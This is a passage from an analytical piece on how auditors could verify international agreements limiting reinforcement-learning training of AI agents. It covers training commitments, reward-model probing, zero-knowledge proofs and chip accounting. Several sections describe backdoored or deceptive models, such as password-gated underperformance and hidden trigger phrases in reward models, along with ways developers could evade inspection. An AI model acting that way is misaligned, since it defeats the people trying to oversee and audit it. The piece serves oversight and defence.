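Shavit's example rules limit the amount or kind of training, but a later proposal targets agents. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, and mentions a ban on RL methods that can create systems able to plan over long time horizons.

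| Rule | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Limit on total computing | Every update and every rollout, including discarded ones, plus the computing spent on scoring, critics and teachers |
| No code for cyberattacks in the training data | Prompts, rollouts, hidden tests, and the training data of any reward model or teacher |
| Limit on the share of RL steps | The update code and the origin of the text in each batch |
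| Cap on benchmark performance after a set amount of RL on code | Prompts, tools, scoring rule, rollouts, any teacher's training record, and the final weights for testing |
| Ban on RL that creates long-horizon planners | Environment code, limits on turns and tokens, discount, scoring rule, starting weights, and tests of the final model |

A limit on the share of RL steps is easy to evade because the developer decides how much computation each step does. Suppose a model gets 990,000 steps of ordinary training and 10,000 RL updates with 1,024 rollouts each, so RL makes up 1% of the steps. With 4,096 rollouts per update, the developer could use the same number of rollouts in 2,500 updates, and RL's share would fall to about 0.25%. Limiting RL's share of compute instead would close this loophole.

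A limit on RL for code generation has to specify how to divide up a mixed run. If half the prompts are programming tasks with 2,000-token answers and half are mathematics problems with 200-token answers, programming accounts for 50% of the prompts but 91% of the tokens. The limit also has to define code generation. An agent that corrects invoices by writing short scripts is rewarded for the invoice, but training still makes the successful scripts more likely. The auditor can find those scripts in the rollouts, but needs the definition to decide whether they count.

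The ban on long-horizon planners is the hardest of these rules to apply because it concerns what a method can produce, and no committed object contains that information. The auditor can only look for signs in the settings that the method could produce such a planner, and then test the model.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give less attention to RL in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. They concentrate on checking that nobody is carrying out a large pretraining run, because the size of such a run is sometimes a proxy for risk, but they acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover post-training.

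### What the auditor can read

Many of the objects that describe an RL run exist before it starts, so an auditor could read them then. Harack and colleagues describe a licensing system that keeps the training chips locked until somebody has examined the training plan, which contains the data, algorithms and settings. Examining the plan after the run is easier to arrange, but a developer could then finish a forbidden run before anyone noticed.

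Long episodes are the most obvious sign that a run is training an agent. The settings give a maximum number of turns, but the rollouts are better evidence, since a run that allows 200 turns may rarely use more than three. The discount γ also matters if the run has one. With γ of 0.999 per token, a reward 10,000 tokens away has a weight of 0.005%, so the run barely rewards planning that far ahead. With γ of 0.9999, the weight is 37%. GRPO normally has no discount, so only episode length limits how far ahead the run rewards planning.

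A list of tool names alone can mislead an auditor. A tool called "run command" lets an agent do anything its sandbox and network connection permit, whereas "find invoice" may query only one table in a database. The auditor needs the tools' code and the network rules, which the developer should already have committed to as part of the environment.

Checker code and rubrics show the developer's intentions most directly. If a rubric awards a point for finishing without asking the user for help, the developer wanted an agent that works alone. If a checker scores only the finished invoice, asking for help is neither rewarded nor punished, so the auditor has to read the rollouts to see which habits the training strengthened.

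Even readable code can hide something, and Harack and colleagues give the example of training code that makes a model perform poorly unless the user supplies a password. They think the algorithm may be the most sensitive thing a developer has to declare, so developers will resist letting people read it. Harack and colleagues also doubt that automated checks alone would be enough. They suggest that agreements could require simple, modular code, which is easier to inspect.

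### Probing a reward model

A reward model's hash and weights don't show what it rewards, so the auditor has to submit responses and study the scores.

An auditor can best test whether a reward model favours acting without permission by comparing pairs of responses. The auditor takes real rollouts in which the agent asked first, removes the question and compares the scores before and after. Removing a sentence also shortens the response, so the auditor needs control pairs in which the removed sentence is equally long but about something else. If the reward model adds 0.1 on average for not asking, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, about 200 pairs give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

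This finds only the preferences that the auditor thinks to test. A developer could train a reward model to behave normally except when a response contains a particular four-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁰ such phrases, so an auditor would be very unlikely to find the right one by guessing.

For a finished run, the auditor has to search only the rollouts, because a phrase that raised the score much would have become more common as training went on. The auditor could fit a simple formula that predicts each score from features such as correctness, length and tone, then read the rollouts whose scores it predicts least accurately.

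The same tests apply to a reference policy or a teacher, since either can act as a hidden reward. The auditor compares the probabilities that the policy or teacher gives to the two responses.

Probing can also expose the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues note that a state could test whether another state's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so discover a military weakness. The developer will want to inspect the probes before running them, but could then prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a neutral third party see more of both sides' material, or comparing the results of private tests written by several parties, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

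### Two cases where the settings mislead

In the first case, a developer trains a general language model to write programs. Each episode is one prompt and one answer, the model has no tools, and unit tests decide the reward. The run is narrow in episode length and tools, but an answer may include thousands of tokens of reasoning in which the model breaks a problem into parts, tries an approach and abandons it. After training, anyone can write a short program that runs the model's code, returns the output and asks for the next step. That program is not in the transcript because the training never used it. Shavit's example of a dangerous system is a heavily trained model that writes and executes code to find and exploit security flaws, and single-turn training could teach much of the skill this requires.

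In the second case, a developer trains a controller for a building's heating. The controller makes a decision every five minutes for a simulated week, 2,016 in all, and its reward depends on energy use and comfort. It is a small network that started from random weights, and whatever a user does, it can only turn the heating up, turn it down or leave it alone. A rule based on episode length would still class it as a long-horizon planner.

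| | Programming run | Heating run |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an episode | One answer | 2,016 decisions |
| Available actions | Any text | Three |
| Starting model | General language model | Small network with random weights |
| Conclusion from episode length alone | Tool | Agent |
| Conclusion from all the commitments | Possibly the core of an agent | Tool |

The starting weights and the range of actions are better evidence here than the length of the episode. If the developer had put a general language model with a command line in charge of the heating, training it in the same environment with the same reward could have taught it to pursue a goal for a week by whatever means the command line allowed.

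The transcript doesn't show how much agentic skill the programming run built, but it makes this easier to test because it gives the auditor the weights from before and after the RL stage. The auditor can connect both models to the same tools and give them the same tasks. If the earlier model finishes 12 of 100 tasks and the later one 31, the gap is more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence that the run made the model a better agent. A model may need some practice with tools before its skill shows. Shavit's list includes benchmarks that involve fine-tuning the model on a task, so the auditor could also give both models the same short training with tools and test them again.

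### Three approaches compared

So far we have assumed that the developer commits to everything that affects the weights. Some auditors may prefer to ask for less. They could check only the data, the weights and the amount of computation, or ignore the training and test the finished model.

| Question | Data, weights and computing | Finished model only | Every object |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing did the run use? | Answered, if the count includes rollouts and scoring | Not answered | Answered |
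| What did the run reward? | Not answered | Not answered | Mostly answered, except for preferences that probing misses |
| How does the model behave on chosen tests? | Needs separate tests | Answered | Needs separate tests |
| Did the developer train anything else? | Gives an upper limit on the computing available for it | Not answered | Not answered |

#### Data, weights and computing

The case for counting computing is that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and nobody can copy like a file, and that a few factories make the most advanced ones. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done. A verifier reruns some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

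Developers may also accept this approach more readily because it exposes fewer secrets. Harack and colleagues make a similar point about blunt limits on how a developer may connect its chips, since the other side can check these limits without learning what the chips are for. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort.

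These arguments are strong for pretraining, where the amount of compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. They are weaker for RL, because two runs with the same prompts, settings and compute can reward opposite behaviour. Shavit also notes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities from the compute used to train it.

#### The finished model

Some auditors don't mind how a developer trained a model as long as it behaves acceptably. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose, which works in a fixed order:

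1. The auditor chooses a formula for scoring the model and the range of scores that it will accept.
2. The developer turns the formula and the model's architecture into a set of equations and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer computes the score on those texts and proves that it came from the committed weights.
5. The auditor checks the proof and confirms that the score falls in the accepted range.

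Because the weights come before the texts, the developer can't train the model to do well on the test.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but only once per model. By the figure they cite, Kaizen, the system that proves each training step, takes 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. The time their own method takes doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

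Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing each kind of operation separately on made-up numbers and adding up the results. They did not measure a complete proof for a real model, and part of the figure for the 13-billion-weight model is interpolated. All the estimates are for one text of 512 tokens. If the time grows in proportion to the number of texts, a test with 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours for the largest model.

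The score can be any formula the auditor can compute from the model's output, such as the difference in loss between two sets of texts. For example, an auditor could test the invoice agent by writing one continuation in which the agent asks for permission and another in which it acts at once. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the losses are 1.61 and 0.51. The gap of 1.10 means the model is three times as likely to produce the second text.

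That result covers only two wordings that the auditor supplied. The protocol measures the probability the model assigns to given texts, and the published version doesn't let the model generate its own text or respond to tools. An agent's episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens, with each action depending on earlier replies, so the method is currently better suited to checking knowledge or tone than autonomy. The developer also sees the test texts once the weights are fixed, so an auditor needs new ones for the next model.

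Liang and colleagues deliberately leave out the training process, so their proof shows nothing about the data, the reward or the model's origin. They warn readers not to treat it as a guarantee of safety or provenance. An auditor who also has a training transcript would need evidence that the proof and the transcript concern the same model, because the proof uses a different kind of commitment from the transcript's hash and covers a whole-number copy of the weights.

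Any test of a finished model can also miss some of its abilities. Harack and colleagues describe evaluations as a lower bound on capability, since users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. A model that performs well only when given a password would score low on a test run without it, and the proof of that score would still be valid.

#### Every object

The full set of commitments could help an auditor detect a model trained to fail without a password. If the developer used RL to teach this behaviour, the scoring rule must have given higher scores to wrong answers when the password was missing. The auditor could find that rule, as well as the password in the rollouts. If the developer taught the behaviour before RL began, the auditor would also need the earlier records.

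The developer can reveal some objects later. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, in which a party opens its commitments after a delay, perhaps one that shortens as trust grows. A rubric might stay sealed until the developer has retired the model. They warn that if nobody ever opens any commitments, the escrow may contain lies. They also suggest that an agreement could subject committed algorithms to tests that nobody has invented yet. A developer thinking of cheating would then have to worry that a future test could expose it, and refusing a reasonable test would make it look guilty.

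The main argument against this approach is that it requires access to a great deal of sensitive material and still may not answer the question. Even if an auditor reads every rubric and probes every reward model, the programming run above will seem to be producing a narrow tool until somebody tests the final weights.

Harack and colleagues recommend combining an assessment of the training plan, a proof that the developer followed it, and an evaluation of the model. They calculate that if a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, independent check, it has a 1% chance of getting past both. But reading the commitments and testing the model are not fully independent, because both depend on the auditor thinking of the right question. An auditor who never considers flattery is likely to miss it in both the reward model and the finished model, so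 the true risk is higher than multiplying the two chances would give.

The full set of commitments, together with tests of the weights before and after RL, is still the best choice for an auditor who wants to tell a tool from an agent. An auditor who enforces only a compute limit needs much less.

### Undeclared training

A verified record of declared training does not rule out undeclared training. The developer chooses which runs to declare, and could keep a complete record of one while training another model elsewhere. Shavit makes this point about companies that voluntarily publish hashed transcripts. Harack and colleagues explain it as an imbalance in the burden of proof, since a developer can easily show that a run took place but can't directly show that no other run did.

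Accounting for a developer's chip-hours limits how much training it could leave out of the registry, but small runs could still go undetected. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the registry accounts for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough to repeat Qwen3's 17,920-chip-hour RL run 20 times or its on-policy distillation 200 times. To rule out even one of these RL runs, the developer would have to account for more than 99.75% of its chip-hours. Ruling out one distillation would require more than 99.975%. RL on a much larger model would use more compute and be easier to detect.

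Limits on connections between chips have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart consider groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside, so a developer could serve a model to users but not train a very large one across many groups. A single group could still supply the 17,920 chip-hours in under six days.

In Shavit's system, inspectors check the logged weight hashes on a random sample of chips. Smaller runs use fewer chips, so they are harder to catch. Shavit estimates that for a developer with 100,000 chips, inspectors must make about 3,000 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of PaLM, a large language model from 2022. For a run the size of GPT-3, which took about an eighth as much computing, they need about 24,000. The guarantee covers only the chips that the developer allows inspectors to monitor. Many older chips lack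 the necessary security features, and governments may not know where they are.

A developer could also take the final weights of a declared run and train them further in private. If the developer deploys the altered model and the auditor can inspect it, its weights won't match the last record. If the developer keeps the altered copy for its own use, the auditor may never see it. Harack and colleagues note that small changes to a model take little compute, so they suggest keeping all copies of a controlled model in a few secure places.

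Staff may notice what hardware checks miss, since an engineer who worked on an undeclared run would know about it even if the developer had logged nothing. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and note that they have strong precedent. But Harack and colleagues think that relying on staff puts far more secrets at risk than monitoring hardware does, so a state may refuse interviews about the projects that another state most wants to check.
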